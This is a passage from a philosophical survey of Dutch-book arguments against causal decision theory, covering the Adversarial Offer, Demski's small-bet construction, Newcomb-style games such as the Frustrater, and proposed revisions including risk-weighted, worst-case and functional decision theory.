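The bookie in a Dutch book is usually required to know no more than her customer. Someone who has already seen a race can take money from anyone willing to bet on it, and the losers need not be irrational. The seller in the opt-out case seems to break this rule, because she knows what she predicted on Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with their variant in which an outside predictor fills the boxes, so the seller knows no more than the buyer.

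A defender of CDT can rightly say that this only moves the unfair advantage to the predictor, whose knowledge of the buyer still determines which box is full. That advantage explains why, on Tuesday, the buyer loses on average to a seller who is as ignorant as he is, but it doesn't excuse Monday's payment. The seller collects the 20 cents whatever is in the boxes, even if nobody opens them. The buyer pays because of a forecast about himself that he can make as well as she can. Losing to a better-informed bookie is excusable if the loser couldn't have known the deal was bad, but this buyer knows the rule the predictor used to fill the boxes and could refuse both offers.

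The Monday decision also weakens one defence of the original purchase. A causal theorist could say that the average loss of 25 cents came from probabilities conditional on buying, which he does not accept as a guide to action. But on Monday, CDT's own formula gives the same loss using the buyer's unconditional credences about the boxes. He is prepared to pay 20 cents because of that figure, so he cannot dismiss it as an evidentialist's way of counting.

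It is harder to say whether a certain loss over time shows that someone is irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and CDT is a version of expected utility maximisation. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but reject one against CDT. But they acknowledge that one can accept expected utility for other reasons, and they call for caution and more research on cases with several decisions. If Spencer is right about the two selves in his insurance game, a certain loss can result from choices that are each rational.

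In the opt-out case, the certain loss is the 20 cents the buyer pays to avoid buying a box. That is a sensible price for somebody who otherwise expects to buy one, just as it was for the buyer's wife. The payment therefore counts against CDT only if the theory recommends the purchase and the purchase is a mistake, the same premises that were disputed in the one-day version. A causal theorist who defends the purchase must also explain why he would pay on Monday to stop himself from making it. One who refuses to judge theories by sequences of choices can ignore Monday's payment, but he must still say what the buyer should do on Tuesday.

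## Can tiny bets exploit any gap between causal and conditional expectations?

The Adversarial Offer and Newcomb Insurance both depend on carefully chosen prizes. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that a bookie doesn't need them. He claims that whenever U and V differ for an act the agent thinks he might perform, a bookie can add two small side deals and make a certain profit from a follower of CDT.

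The idea came from a game of matching pennies in abramdemski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), where the opponent sees the agent's move before choosing its own. The side of the coin the agent shows always earns 0, and the other side would have earned 1. After many rounds, a CDT agent chooses almost at random and expects ½ from each side, although it gets 0 every time. It would keep playing even if it could stay out and collect ¼. Demski proposed that nobody should be able to systematically correct a rational agent's causal expectations, and he suspected that a bookie could turn the error into a sure loss.

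### The early version

His first example, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, adds bets to Death in Damascus, with a Death who never guesses wrong. The man is evenly torn, so under CDT he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in either city. As part of the same choice, he may pay 1 util (a unit of utility) for a bet that pays 3 if he survives. CDT values this at ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has chosen a city, he treats his choice as evidence and sees no chance of surviving. The bookie then offers him 0.5 if he agrees to pay her 3 should he survive. He accepts, and because the two payments of 3 cancel, he has lost 0.5 overall. She would have offered the second deal even if he had refused the first.

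Alex Appel doubted that the trick would work outside unstable problems like this one. In his counterexample, an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10, and it loses 1,000 if a cosmic ray hits it. The agent expects to go left. If it goes right, the most likely explanation is that a ray disrupted its reasoning, so V(right) is about −1,010 while U(right) is about −10. Suppose the bookie charges 1 util for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits it. Going right is then worth −10 + 12 − 1 = 1, more than going left, so it is no longer evidence of a ray.

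Demski answered with much smaller bets. He put the chance of a ray at one in a million and the chance that the agent goes right as an experiment at one in a billion. The deals are:

- Before deciding, the agent pays one millionth of a util for a bet that pays 2 utils if it goes right and a ray hits it. By its ordinary credences, the bet is worth about two millionths.
- While it is deciding, the bookie offers a tenth of a millionth to take the bet back.

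If the agent accepts both, it is down nine tenths of a millionth, with nothing gained.

The subtraction is correct, but it doesn't follow that CDT is to blame. Going right doesn't cause cosmic rays, so under CDT the chance of a ray stays at one in a million. An agent considering going right therefore values the bet at two millionths, twenty times what the bookie offers. The agent sells only because it intends to go left, where the bet can't pay, and an EDT agent that intended to go left would sell for the same reason. Demski has since marked the note as superseded.

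### The revised argument

In 2020, Demski published a version in which the bet is worth exactly nothing by the causal formula. Let a be the act for which U and V differ, and let X be the utility the agent actually gets from his original decision. The bet is void unless he does a. If he does a and V(a) is the higher figure, the bet pays him X − U(a), and he pays the bookie when that is negative. If U(a) is higher, the bet pays U(a) − X. The argument then runs:

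1. Right up to the choice, the agent has a positive credence, P(a), that he will do a.
2. U(a) and V(a) differ.
3. Before deciding, he values the bet by his ordinary credences, which makes it worth P(a) × |V(a) − U(a)|. The bookie charges less than this, say 2d, so he buys.
4. While deciding, he may combine any act with selling the bet back for d, and he evaluates these combinations causally.
5. The side deals don't change his credences about his act or about the states.
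6. So he sells the bet back whatever he does, and loses d.

The last step follows because he expects X to equal U(a) when he evaluates a causally, so the bet's expected payoff is U(a) − U(a) = 0, and d is better than nothing. If he does anything else, the bet is void and d is again better than nothing.

Newcomb's problem can supply the numbers. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that he will take one box, and the predictor is 90% accurate. His credence that the million is there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so U(one box) is $180,000 and V(one box) is $900,000. At a millionth of full size, Demski's bet pays the player 82 cents if he takes one box and finds the million, and costs him 18 cents if he takes one box and finds nothing. Beforehand it is worth

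0.1 × (0.9 × 82 − 0.1 × 18) = 7.2 cents

and the bookie charges him 4. While he is choosing, he values the bet, on the supposition that he takes one box, at

0.18 × 82 − 0.82 × 18 = 0

so he is glad to sell it for 2 cents. If he takes both boxes, the bet is void and he is also glad to sell. Either way he loses 2 cents. A follower of EDT would sell only if he took both boxes. If he took one, he would value the bet at 72 cents and keep it.

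The bookie needs only U(a), V(a) and P(a), which the player also knows, and doesn't have to guess what he will do. Some readers objected that the player learns something between the deals, because he is considering a particular act by the time he sells. Demski replied that considering an act is different from learning that one will perform it, and that a player who would sell no matter what he learned should never have bought.

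A player who foresees all this might refuse to buy. The bookie can respond as in the Damascus example, by offering 2 cents to any player who will take her side of the bet, whether or not he bought it earlier. While choosing, he would accept, since he then values the bet at nothing. Looking ahead by his ordinary credences, he expects to lose 5.2 cents if he doesn't buy (2 − 7.2) and 2 cents if he does. So he buys, much as the buyer in the opt-out case paid on Monday to protect himself from what he would do on Tuesday.

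### Why the bets have to be small

Selling the bet back adds the same 2 cents to either choice, so the side deals give the player no reason to change his mind as long as his credences stay the same. At full size, though, the bet pays $820,000 or costs $180,000. If his credence in the million rose by one point to 19%, the bet would be worth $10,000 if he took one box and nothing if he took both. Since that is ten times the $1,000 he gains by taking both, he would start leaning towards one box. That would make the million seem likelier, and the bookie would no longer be dealing with the decision she had priced. For a bet a millionth of the size, the same shift in credence is worth one cent.

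Demski's general remedy is to keep the bets smaller than the difference in utility between the acts, since an attractive bet is still attractive when scaled down. He concedes that this may not always be enough, because even the smallest bet can make one of two exactly tied acts better than the other.

The possible loss also shrinks with the probability of the act. The table gives the most that the Newcomb player would pay for the bet, with the prizes still at a millionth of full size and the bet's terms adjusted to his credence:

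| His credence that he will take one box | Most he would pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 cents |
| 1% | 0.79 cents |
| 0.1% | 0.08 cents |
| 0 | nothing |

The bookie can't raise the stakes to make up for an act being rare, because large bets may change what the agent chooses. On the traditional view of Dutch books, any certain loss, however small, is irrational. Demski is also drawn to a more lenient standard for agents with limited computing power, on which they will inevitably lose a little to clever bookies and need only avoid losing a lot. By that standard, an agent could reasonably let U and V differ more for acts it is unlikely to perform.

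### Does the agent know what he will do?

The bottom row of the table describes the traditional two-boxer. He knows that he follows CDT and that CDT recommends taking both boxes, so he is sure he will take both and would pay nothing for a bet that he takes one. It is unclear what V(one box) means for him, since a conditional probability is normally undefined when the condition has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as a problem for EDT when the agent is deterministic and has an accurate enough description of itself.

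Demski accepts that his argument doesn't cover acts the agent is certain not to perform. U and V must agree for an act the agent is certain to perform. A two-boxer can accept this too, since both formulas value taking both boxes at $101,000 when the agent is sure he will do it. The theories can therefore keep recommending different acts forever, even if the expected value each assigns to the act it recommends is accurate.

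Demski thinks such certainty is rare. Even a deterministic agent may be unable to work out its choice in advance, because it would have to finish the calculation first. One could also build an agent to refuse any act it can prove it will take, so that it never has such a proof. He also argues that CDT is meant as advice for everybody, including people who don't follow it and people who are unsure whether they will. Causal theorists make the same assumption about EDT when they criticise it with cases that none of its followers would ever face. Under CDT, the undecided player with a 10% credence in one-boxing should sell the bet.

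Demski conjectures that U and V will converge for an agent that learns over many decisions. If they differ widely for some act, the agent can learn something valuable by trying it, provided that it cares about the future and no single mistake could be disastrous. He allows that the difference may last when those conditions don't hold.

If an act *a* has probability zero, the bookie can build only part of a Dutch book. The bookie pays the agent to take a bet that looks worthless, then offers to cancel it for a fee if the agent is about to do *a*. A CDT agent would rather do *a* and pay the fee than do *a* and keep the bet. But the agent doesn't do *a*, so he keeps the bookie's money.

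Self-knowledge protects a causal theorist well in Newcomb's problem, where he can be certain of taking both boxes and still think it best. Schwarz proves a lemma about sequences of choices that supports this defence. If a plan has the highest causal expected utility for an agent who is sure he will follow it, then when he has carried out part of the plan, the rest is still best by that measure.

In the Adversarial Offer, no such plan exists, because no option is ratifiable. If the buyer has deliberated as Joyce recommends, he buys each box with probability ½, and U and V differ by 75 cents for each purchase. Demski's bet on box 1 would pay him $1.50 if he took that box and found it empty, and cost him $1.50 if he found it full. The bet would be worth 37.5 cents to him before he chose and nothing while he was choosing. The bookie could therefore sell him the bet beforehand and buy it back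 for almost nothing as he chose, making a certain profit from a buyer who already loses 25 cents on average.

One reader of Demski's note suggested another way for an agent to avoid the losing trades. Whenever he is about to act, he could treat that as new evidence and keep reconsidering forever. He would never complete the trades, but CDT would also never yield a decision.

### Slips and forced experiments

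In a 2021 newsletter, MIRI published Demski's opinion that the problem of how to evaluate acts one might not take was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. The newsletter also highlighted a critique by Alex Mennen, who asked where the positive probabilities of such acts come from. A common answer is that a learning agent must sometimes try each act at random, but Mennen pointed out that the agent doesn't choose those random acts.

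In the Newcomb example, suppose the player always intends to take both boxes, but a device overrides him one time in ten and makes him take one. (The predictor foresees the device's behaviour as accurately as she foresees his.) He buys the bet for 4 cents, then chooses to take both boxes and sell. Nine times out of ten this happens and he loses 2 cents. The tenth time, the device makes him take one box with the bet still in hand. The bet is then worth 72 cents on average, so he is 68 cents ahead. Over all ten, he gains an average of 5 cents per round:

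0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 68 = 5

If the device let him decide whether to sell when it overrode him, he would keep the bet, because U(one box) describes what to expect from choosing one box, and he would know he hadn't chosen it.

Demski answers that this player escapes the loss, but that CDT still recommends the losing sale to him because it ranks taking one box and selling above taking one box and keeping the bet. I think this is weaker than Demski's argument needs, because nobody can follow advice about an act that only a device can select. Another reader proposed treating the output of the agent's deliberation as the act and any slip as a chance event in the world. CDT then handles the cosmic ray correctly. An agent that intends to go left still has a one in a million chance of being hit by a ray and ending up on the right, so it values its bet at two millionths and refuses to sell it for a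 tenth of a millionth.

This reply works when the agent is unsure whether he will carry out his choice. It doesn't help somebody who hasn't yet worked out what he will choose, or the buyer who is evenly torn between two boxes.

Mennen also considered an agent whose uncertainty comes from information he expects to receive before he acts. The agent's credences may change by the time he chooses, which would change the value of the bet. The Newcomb player would refuse to sell for 2 cents if he came to think he was more than 12.5% likely to take one box, because his credence in the million would then be above 20%. If the bet instead used the value of U(a) at the last moment, the agent would expect to do a only if it looked best by then, and Mennen argues that the agent wouldn't buy. Demski restricts his claim to acts that still have a positive probability immediately before the decision.

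### Which premises can a causal theorist reject?

One reader objected, correctly, that CDT is a rule for making decisions and not for forming beliefs, so its follower never believes the causal figures. The argument doesn't require him to believe them, because selling the bet is part of his choice and CDT covers choices. Buying the bet is also a choice, but there CDT agrees with the ordinary credences, because the purchase doesn't influence the later act and the player can only forecast it.

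A causal theorist could instead deny that U and V differ. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, reports that some philosophers think a deliberating agent should regard his acts as evidentially independent of the past. Then P(K | A) equals P(K) in Newcomb's problem, and there is no gap to bet on. But the player would have to disregard the predictor's record when considering his own choice, however good that record was. In the Adversarial Offer, he would have to believe that the seller can only guess what he will choose.

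The causal theorist might also deny that the side deals leave his credences unchanged. Demski admits that the laws of probability may need changing for things an agent can influence, but he has seen no convincing proposal. People bet on elections in which they vote, and a tiny bet rarely changes a vote. A causal theorist who rules out such bets needs a reason other than protecting his theory.

Demski responds to the argument by changing the causal expectations. He uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates acts by asking what would happen if the agent performed them, and he wants causal expectations to reflect logical as well as physical connections, so that they match V for every act with a positive probability. Under the definition of CDT used here, this change abandons the theory. With the changed expectations, the undecided Newcomb player would value taking one box at $900,000 and would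 take it.

He does not regard the argument as a proof of EDT either, although he once remarked that only CDT is open to a Dutch book of this kind. Followers of EDT can be vulnerable to other Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs one for a person who wakes an uncertain number of times, without remembering earlier awakenings, and is offered a bet each time.

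## Can causal decision theory be revised to decline the losing bet?

Demski's remedy leads his undecided Newcomb player to take one box. Many causal theorists would prefer a repair that keeps two-boxing. Such a repair could keep the principle of causal dominance, which supports two-boxing but does not require a purchase in the Adversarial Offer, because neither purchase dominates declining. The buyer buys a box only because CDT also requires him to choose the act with the highest U.

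One crude repair is to cross out every causally dominated act and apply EDT to the rest. An agent who follows this rule takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where only two-boxing is left, and refuses the seller in the Adversarial Offer, where all three options are left and EDT recommends declining. But if there were a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that would leave a two-boxer a dollar poorer than a one-boxer, two-boxing would no longer dominate, and the agent would take one box. A causal theorist would not want the answer to depend on such a remote possibility, so he needs a better-justified rule. Philosophers were already looking for one after Egan's case of the assassin. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, for example, Wedgwood outlined a theory meant to stay as close as possible to CDT while agreeing with Egan about his examples.

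### An envelope beside two boxes

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing but think that CDT gives the wrong answer in the Frustrater, their game with a $40 envelope and two boxes:

| | He predicted box A | He predicted box B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

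CDT always favours one of the boxes, but Spencer and Wells think the player should take the envelope. People who take the envelope get $40 every time, while people who take a box usually get nothing. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that one-boxers did better because their boxes held more money. People who take a box here can't say this about those who take the envelope, because the boxes hold $100 in total for every player. In the Adversarial Offer, too, at least one box is always full, so every buyer could have made $2.

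Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, gives another reason to trust a comparison of wealth here more than in Newcomb's problem. If both Newcomb boxes were transparent, people who insisted on leaving the $1,000 would still end up richer, although one-boxers and two-boxers typically agree that leaving it would be a bad choice. The Frustrater has no such variant, because a sensible player who could see into the boxes would take a full one, so nobody could predict her reliably.

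Spencer and Wells argue that Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater differ in whether a player can knowingly maximise U. A two-boxer can know that she will take both boxes and that doing so maximises U. In the Frustrater, a player who knows which box she will take thinks the other box has a higher U, and a player who knows she will take the envelope thinks each box has a higher U than the envelope. They conclude that U can't guide her choice and so can't be what makes it rational. On their rule, an agent has to maximise U only when she can do so knowingly.

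They also give an everyday example. A commuter knows that the ferry is the second-fastest way home, and that one of two highways is slightly faster and the other much slower. She believes that commuters think alike, so whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one.

### Is the envelope only for cautious people?

Solomon thinks people favour the envelope because it is safe. His version of CDT uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility. An act's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, with each gain weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least the better outcome. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Solomon's cautious agent has r(p) = p², so a gain with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

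The usual motivation for such a theory is a pair of choices due to Maurice Allais. In each pair, the agent draws one of 100 tickets and receives a prize in units of utility:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Ordinary value | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, risky | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| First pair, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pair, risky | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
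| Second pair, safer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

Many people choose the safe lottery in the first pair and the risky one in the second. Ordinary expected utility recommends the risky lottery both times, but an agent who squares the probabilities makes the same choices as these people.

In the Frustrater, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Squaring the probabilities makes each box worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, so she takes the envelope. If she instead deliberates until the values she assigns to the options stop changing, and the predictor is 90% accurate, she ends up indifferent between all three options but about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the visible $1,000 raises the worst outcome by $1,000 and leaves the gap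 between the outcomes unchanged.

Solomon concludes that causal theorists can treat the Frustrater as they already treat Allais's lotteries. Those who think risk aversion is rational can adopt risk-weighted CDT. Those who think it is irrational must reject the envelope too, and can explain its appeal the same way they explain the appeal of the safe lottery. Even a cautious player should take a box if she is confident enough that the predictor expected the envelope, so Solomon doesn't claim that everyone must take the envelope. To show that taking the envelope is required whatever her attitude to risk, a critic would have to use the probabilities conditional on her act, which causal theorists reject as a guide to choice.

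Solomon admits that rejecting risk aversion also leaves Spencer's two-room problem unsolved. A risk-averse player who expects to take the envelope will enter the second room, but a risk-neutral one still settles for the $35.

Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral, but Solomon's idea is easy to try on him. (None of the calculations for the Adversarial Offer here and below comes from the authors of these revisions.) A buyer who squares the probabilities values a box at

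−$1 + P(full)² × $3

If the agent thinks he is equally likely to choose either box and is sure he won't decline, each box has a ½ chance of containing $3. He values that chance at $0.75, which is less than the price, so he declines.

But he declines only if he thinks neither box is more than about 58% likely to be full. The buyer who gave box 2 a 70% chance of being full would still buy it, since 0.49 × $3 is $1.47. Deliberation doesn't solve this either, because the more confident he is that he will decline, the more likely he thinks the boxes are to be full. Under the earlier assumptions about the seller's mistakes, his values settle when he gives himself only about a 21% chance of declining.

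The seller can also raise the prize. A buyer who squares probabilities always values the better box at a quarter of the prize or more, so the seller is sure of a sale if the prize is over four times the price. To profit, she has to be more than 75% accurate, compared with more than 50% before. If she is 90% accurate and charges $1, any prize between $4 and $10 works. With a $9 prize, a buyer who gives each box a 50% chance of being full values each at 0.25 × $9 − $1 = $1.25 and buys one, although his average loss is $1 − 0.1 × $9, or 10 cents. With a $4.04 prize, he would lose about 60 cents on average. With ten boxes, the buyer thinks the best one is at least 90% likely to be full, and squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so the seller would need to be right only a little more than 19% of the time.

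Risk aversion therefore makes the buyer harder to exploit, but he can still be exploited. It also gives him a poor reason for declining. He turns down the $3 offer because an even chance of $3 isn't worth a dollar to him, whereas the critics object to buying because the box he buys is 75% likely to be empty.

### Judging each box by its worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a revision that does better. The buyer may have no good reason to settle on one set of probabilities for the boxes. He could instead consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by whichever makes it look worst:

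| | If she probably predicted box 1 | If she probably predicted box 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

He declines, and since he can foresee this, he has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday to cancel the sale. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes. If his credence that the million is there ranges from 10% to 90%, the worst-case expected payoff is $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The rule respects causal dominance in general, because an act that pays more in every state also has a higher worst-case expected payoff.

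His protection depends on how wide his range of credences is. If he thought each box was between 40% and 60% likely to be full, he would buy, because his worst-case expected profit would be 20 cents. But suppose his set of credences includes, for each act, those he would have if he were sure of choosing it. By those credences, a box is worth V(box), so its worst-case value can't be higher than that. He then buys only when buyers gain on average, so the seller can't find a prize that exploits him.

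Borchert gives a reason for having a range of credences. He uses Scott Sturgeon's example of a box of coloured balls, exactly three of which are blue. One of the three has a red spot. A person who draws a ball should be one-third confident that it has a red spot if it is blue, but she has no basis for a precise credence if she doesn't know its colour. Likewise, a player may learn from a predictor's record how likely a box is to be full if she takes it, but not how likely it is to be full overall. U then has no definite value, so she can't use CDT to decide about the envelope.

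A critic could answer that, whatever precise credences she had, some box would beat the envelope. Borchert replies that this doesn't make choosing the envelope irrational, since no single box beats it on all of those credences. In a similar example from Spencer and Wells, the middle of three boxes contains $9, and the outer two contain $0 and $10 in an unknown order. One of the outer boxes is certainly better than the middle one, but the middle one is still the sensible choice.

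She then needs a rule for choosing with a range of credences. Isaac Levi's rule permits the acts that are best on at least one set of probabilities in the range. It rules out both taking the envelope and declining the seller's boxes, because neither is best on any set. The worst-case rule can permit both.

The worst-case rule runs into a problem, though, if the buyer knows he follows it. He then knows he will decline, which suggests that the seller has predicted this and filled both boxes. If he narrowed his credences to fit this evidence, a purchase would be worth about $1.63 even in the worst case. To keep declining, he must leave out what he knows about his own choice. Borchert would allow this, because he denies that credences about one's own options are a proper basis for such decisions. One of his reasons is that these credences are unstable, but in Joyce's version of deliberation the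 agent settles on a stable credence of ½. Joyce also requires an agent to use all the freely available evidence before acting.

The rule can make a player miss a sure gain even when nobody is making predictions. Suppose a stranger has hidden a coin in one hand, and a player's credence that it is in the left hand ranges from 25% to 75%. She can pay $1 for a bet that pays $3 if the coin is in the left hand, or $1 for the same bet on the right. By the worst-case rule each bet is worth −$0.25, so she refuses both. If the second offer came as a surprise after she had refused the first, she would miss a guaranteed $1 profit, because the two bets together cost $2 and pay $3.

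Oesterheld and Conitzer report that some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets. An agent who follows ordinary CDT does, and he loses money in the Adversarial Offer as a result, because the two boxes are roughly complementary. Seamus Bradley argues that agents with imprecise credences should be free to refuse both.

Another drawback, which Borchert acknowledges, is that the rule can lead a person to refuse free information. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $3 if a fair coin has landed heads, so its expected value is 50 cents. There is also a sealed box, which the player thinks is between 10% and 90% likely to be full. A friend offers to tell her whether the coin and the box "match", meaning heads and full or tails and empty. If they match, heads is as likely as the box being full, and if they don't, heads is as likely as the box being empty.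 Either way, her credence in heads ranges from 10% to 90%, the bet's worst expected result is a loss of 70 cents, and she no longer wants it. She would therefore rather not hear the answer, like the follower of EDT who refused to listen to Oliver.

### How badly does each option fail?

No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable, but some may miss by less than others. The theory in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* compares acts in this way, two at a time. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, give its basic quantity as

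I(A, B) = Σ P(K | A) × [u(A & K) − u(B & K)]

On Gallow's theory, A beats B if I(A, B) is higher than I(B, A), where I(A, B) is how much better A would be than B, by the credences the agent would have if he were sure of choosing A. David Barnett, who defends a similar theory, calls this quantity graded ratifiability.

In Newcomb's problem, a player who is sure she will two-box expects $1,000 more than she would get by one-boxing, and a player who is sure she will one-box expects $1,000 less than she would get by two-boxing, so two-boxing is clearly better. In the Frustrater with a perfect predictor, a player who is sure she will take a box expects to get $40 less than the envelope holds, while a player who is sure she will take the envelope expects to get $10 less than a box holds. The envelope's shortfall is smaller, so she takes the envelope.

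For the two boxes at $1 each, the comparison favours buying:

I(box 1, nothing) = −$0.25 − $0 = −$0.25

I(nothing, box 1) = $0 − $1.63 = −$1.63

If the buyer buys box 1, he does 25 cents worse than he would by declining. If he declines, he does about $1.63 worse than he would by buying box 1. The same figures hold for box 2, and the boxes tie with each other, so he buys one. He is even easier to exploit than a follower of ordinary CDT. If the seller is 90% accurate and divides her mistakes about people who decline evenly between the boxes, he buys whenever the prize is above about $1.91, whereas a follower of ordinary CDT who thinks he is equally likely to choose either box would require a prize of at least $2.

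Borchert and Spencer criticise Gallow's theory with a game that differs from the Frustrater only in having $200 between the boxes instead of $100. A player who is sure she will take the envelope now expects to get $60 less than a box holds, while one who is sure she will take a box expects to get only $40 less than the envelope holds, so Gallow's theory now favours the boxes. They object that the predictor frustrates box-takers just as much as before, and that doubling the money does not weaken the case for the envelope. Solomon's cautious player would also switch to a box, since squaring makes the better box worth at least $50.

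They add a choice between taking $40 at once and going on to play the doubled game, which offers the same $40 envelope. If the player thinks she might take a box there, going on counts as bad news by Gallow's measure, even though she could still have the $40. Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects to graded ratifiability more generally, arguing that it conflicts with the platitude that it is always permissible to choose what one knows to be one's best option.

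### Stopping the history earlier

Spencer's own theory develops the idea that a rational agent should maximise only what she can maximise knowingly. As Borchert and Spencer set it out, the agent starts with U, using complete descriptions of history up to the moment of choice. She looks for an act that is best both by her present credences and by the credences she would have if she were sure of choosing it. If there is no such act, she tries again with descriptions that stop a little earlier, and so on. She may eventually reach a description that leaves everything out, at which point the formula becomes V.

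In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes at the start. In the Adversarial Offer, no option passes at the start. Buying a box can't pass later either, because a buyer who is sure he will buy one expects to lose 25 cents, however much history the descriptions include, and he knows that declining pays $0. Declining passes by the time he reaches V, so he declines. The same reasoning applies at every price and prize that would bring the seller an average profit.

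However, a causal decision theorist who revises the theory to decline the losing bet may have to give up causal dominance. Spencer and Wells already gave it up because of a game called the Semi-Frustrater, in which a player presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button earns $100 and the other nothing, and pressing with the right hand always adds $5. The predictor puts the $100 behind the button he expects the player not to press. He is 90% accurate about right-handed presses but only 50% accurate about left-handed ones, so a right-handed press earns $15 on average and a left-handed press $50. Spencer and Wells say the player should use her left hand, even though pressing the same button with her right hand would earn $5 more whatever the predictor did.

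An agent also declines the seller's boxes under an older rule, which ranks ratifiable acts above all others and uses EDT when no act is ratifiable. Spencer and Wells reject this rule because of a game with three shells, J, K and L, which they take from Skyrms. Shell J contains $1 if a reliable predictor expected the player to choose it, and nothing otherwise. Shells K and L are both empty if he predicted J. If he predicted K or L, that shell contains $9 and the other of the two contains $10. Only J is ratifiable, so a player who follows the rule chooses J and earns about $1, although choosing K or L would have earned about $9.

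### A free envelope and a $20 envelope

Borchert and Spencer combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to do justice to both. The player can take a box, take the envelope for nothing or pay $20 for the same envelope. She gets a $40 bonus, whichever option she takes, if the predictors expected her to pay:

| | They predicted box A | They predicted box B | They predicted the free envelope | They predicted paying |
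|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Free envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Envelope for $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

They argue that someone who favours both two-boxing and the Frustrater's envelope should take the free envelope here. The boxes are still a trap, and paying $20 is like leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. But Gallow's theory recommends a box, and Spencer's recommends paying the $20, as EDT does. The worst-case rule recommends the free envelope if the player's set of credences includes near-certainty in each prediction. The free envelope's worst case is then $40, compared with about $20 for paying and about nothing for a box.

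| | Newcomb's problem | Adversarial Offer ($3 prize, 75% accuracy) | Free or $20 envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | Both boxes | Buys | A box |
| Risk-averse CDT, r(p) = p² | Both boxes | Declines only if neither box seems over 58% likely to be full | A box |
| Worst case over a wide set of credences | Both boxes | Declines | Free envelope |
| Gallow's theory | Both boxes | Buys | A box |
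| Spencer's theory | Both boxes | Declines | Envelope for $20 |

The worst-case rule is the only one in the table that both keeps causal dominance and reliably makes its follower refuse the seller. But the follower must sometimes turn down both of two complementary bets and avoid free information, and he must ignore his own forecast that he will decline. A follower of Spencer's theory also reliably refuses the seller, but pays $20 for something he could have had for free.

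Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that anyone who wants advice that doesn't change as they make up their mind must accept some such drawback. He says that no plausible theory giving such stable advice satisfies Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. On its usual reading, the principle requires a choice between two acts to depend only on the cases in which their results differ. The common preferences in Allais's lotteries violate it too, since the two lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100.

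## Do rival theories, or commitments made in advance, do better?

Anyone willing to give up two-boxing does not need these repairs. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and declining the seller's boxes. EDT values a purchase at the buyer's average result, a loss of 25 cents. FDT gives the same figure without treating the purchase as evidence.

### How FDT evaluates the seller's boxes

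*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares an agent and his predictor to two calculators. If one calculator shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, a working calculator on the other side of the world will show the same, although neither affects the other. They match because they compute the same function. A predictor who models an agent's reasoning also computes, more or less accurately, the function the agent uses to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both "subjunctively depend" on that function.

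An agent who follows FDT goes through these steps:

1. He forms a model of the world in which one of the variables is the output of his own decision procedure.
2. For each act A, he sets that variable to A and works out what would change with it, including his act and any forecast based on a model of him. He leaves the probability of everything else as it was.
3. He chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

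With S for a state, such as the contents of the boxes, the formula is

F(A) = Σ P(S | output set to A) × u(A & S)

CDT makes a similar change one step later, setting the act but leaving the forecast unchanged. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the difference: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

In the Adversarial Offer, suppose the buyer sets the output of his decision procedure to "buy box 1". The seller's model of him then gives the same output with 75% probability, so box 1 has a 25% chance of containing $3, and buying it has an expected value of −$0.25. The same is true of box 2, so he declines to buy either. Because he knows on Monday that he will decline, he also doesn't pay the 20 cents that a follower of CDT pays to cancel the sale.

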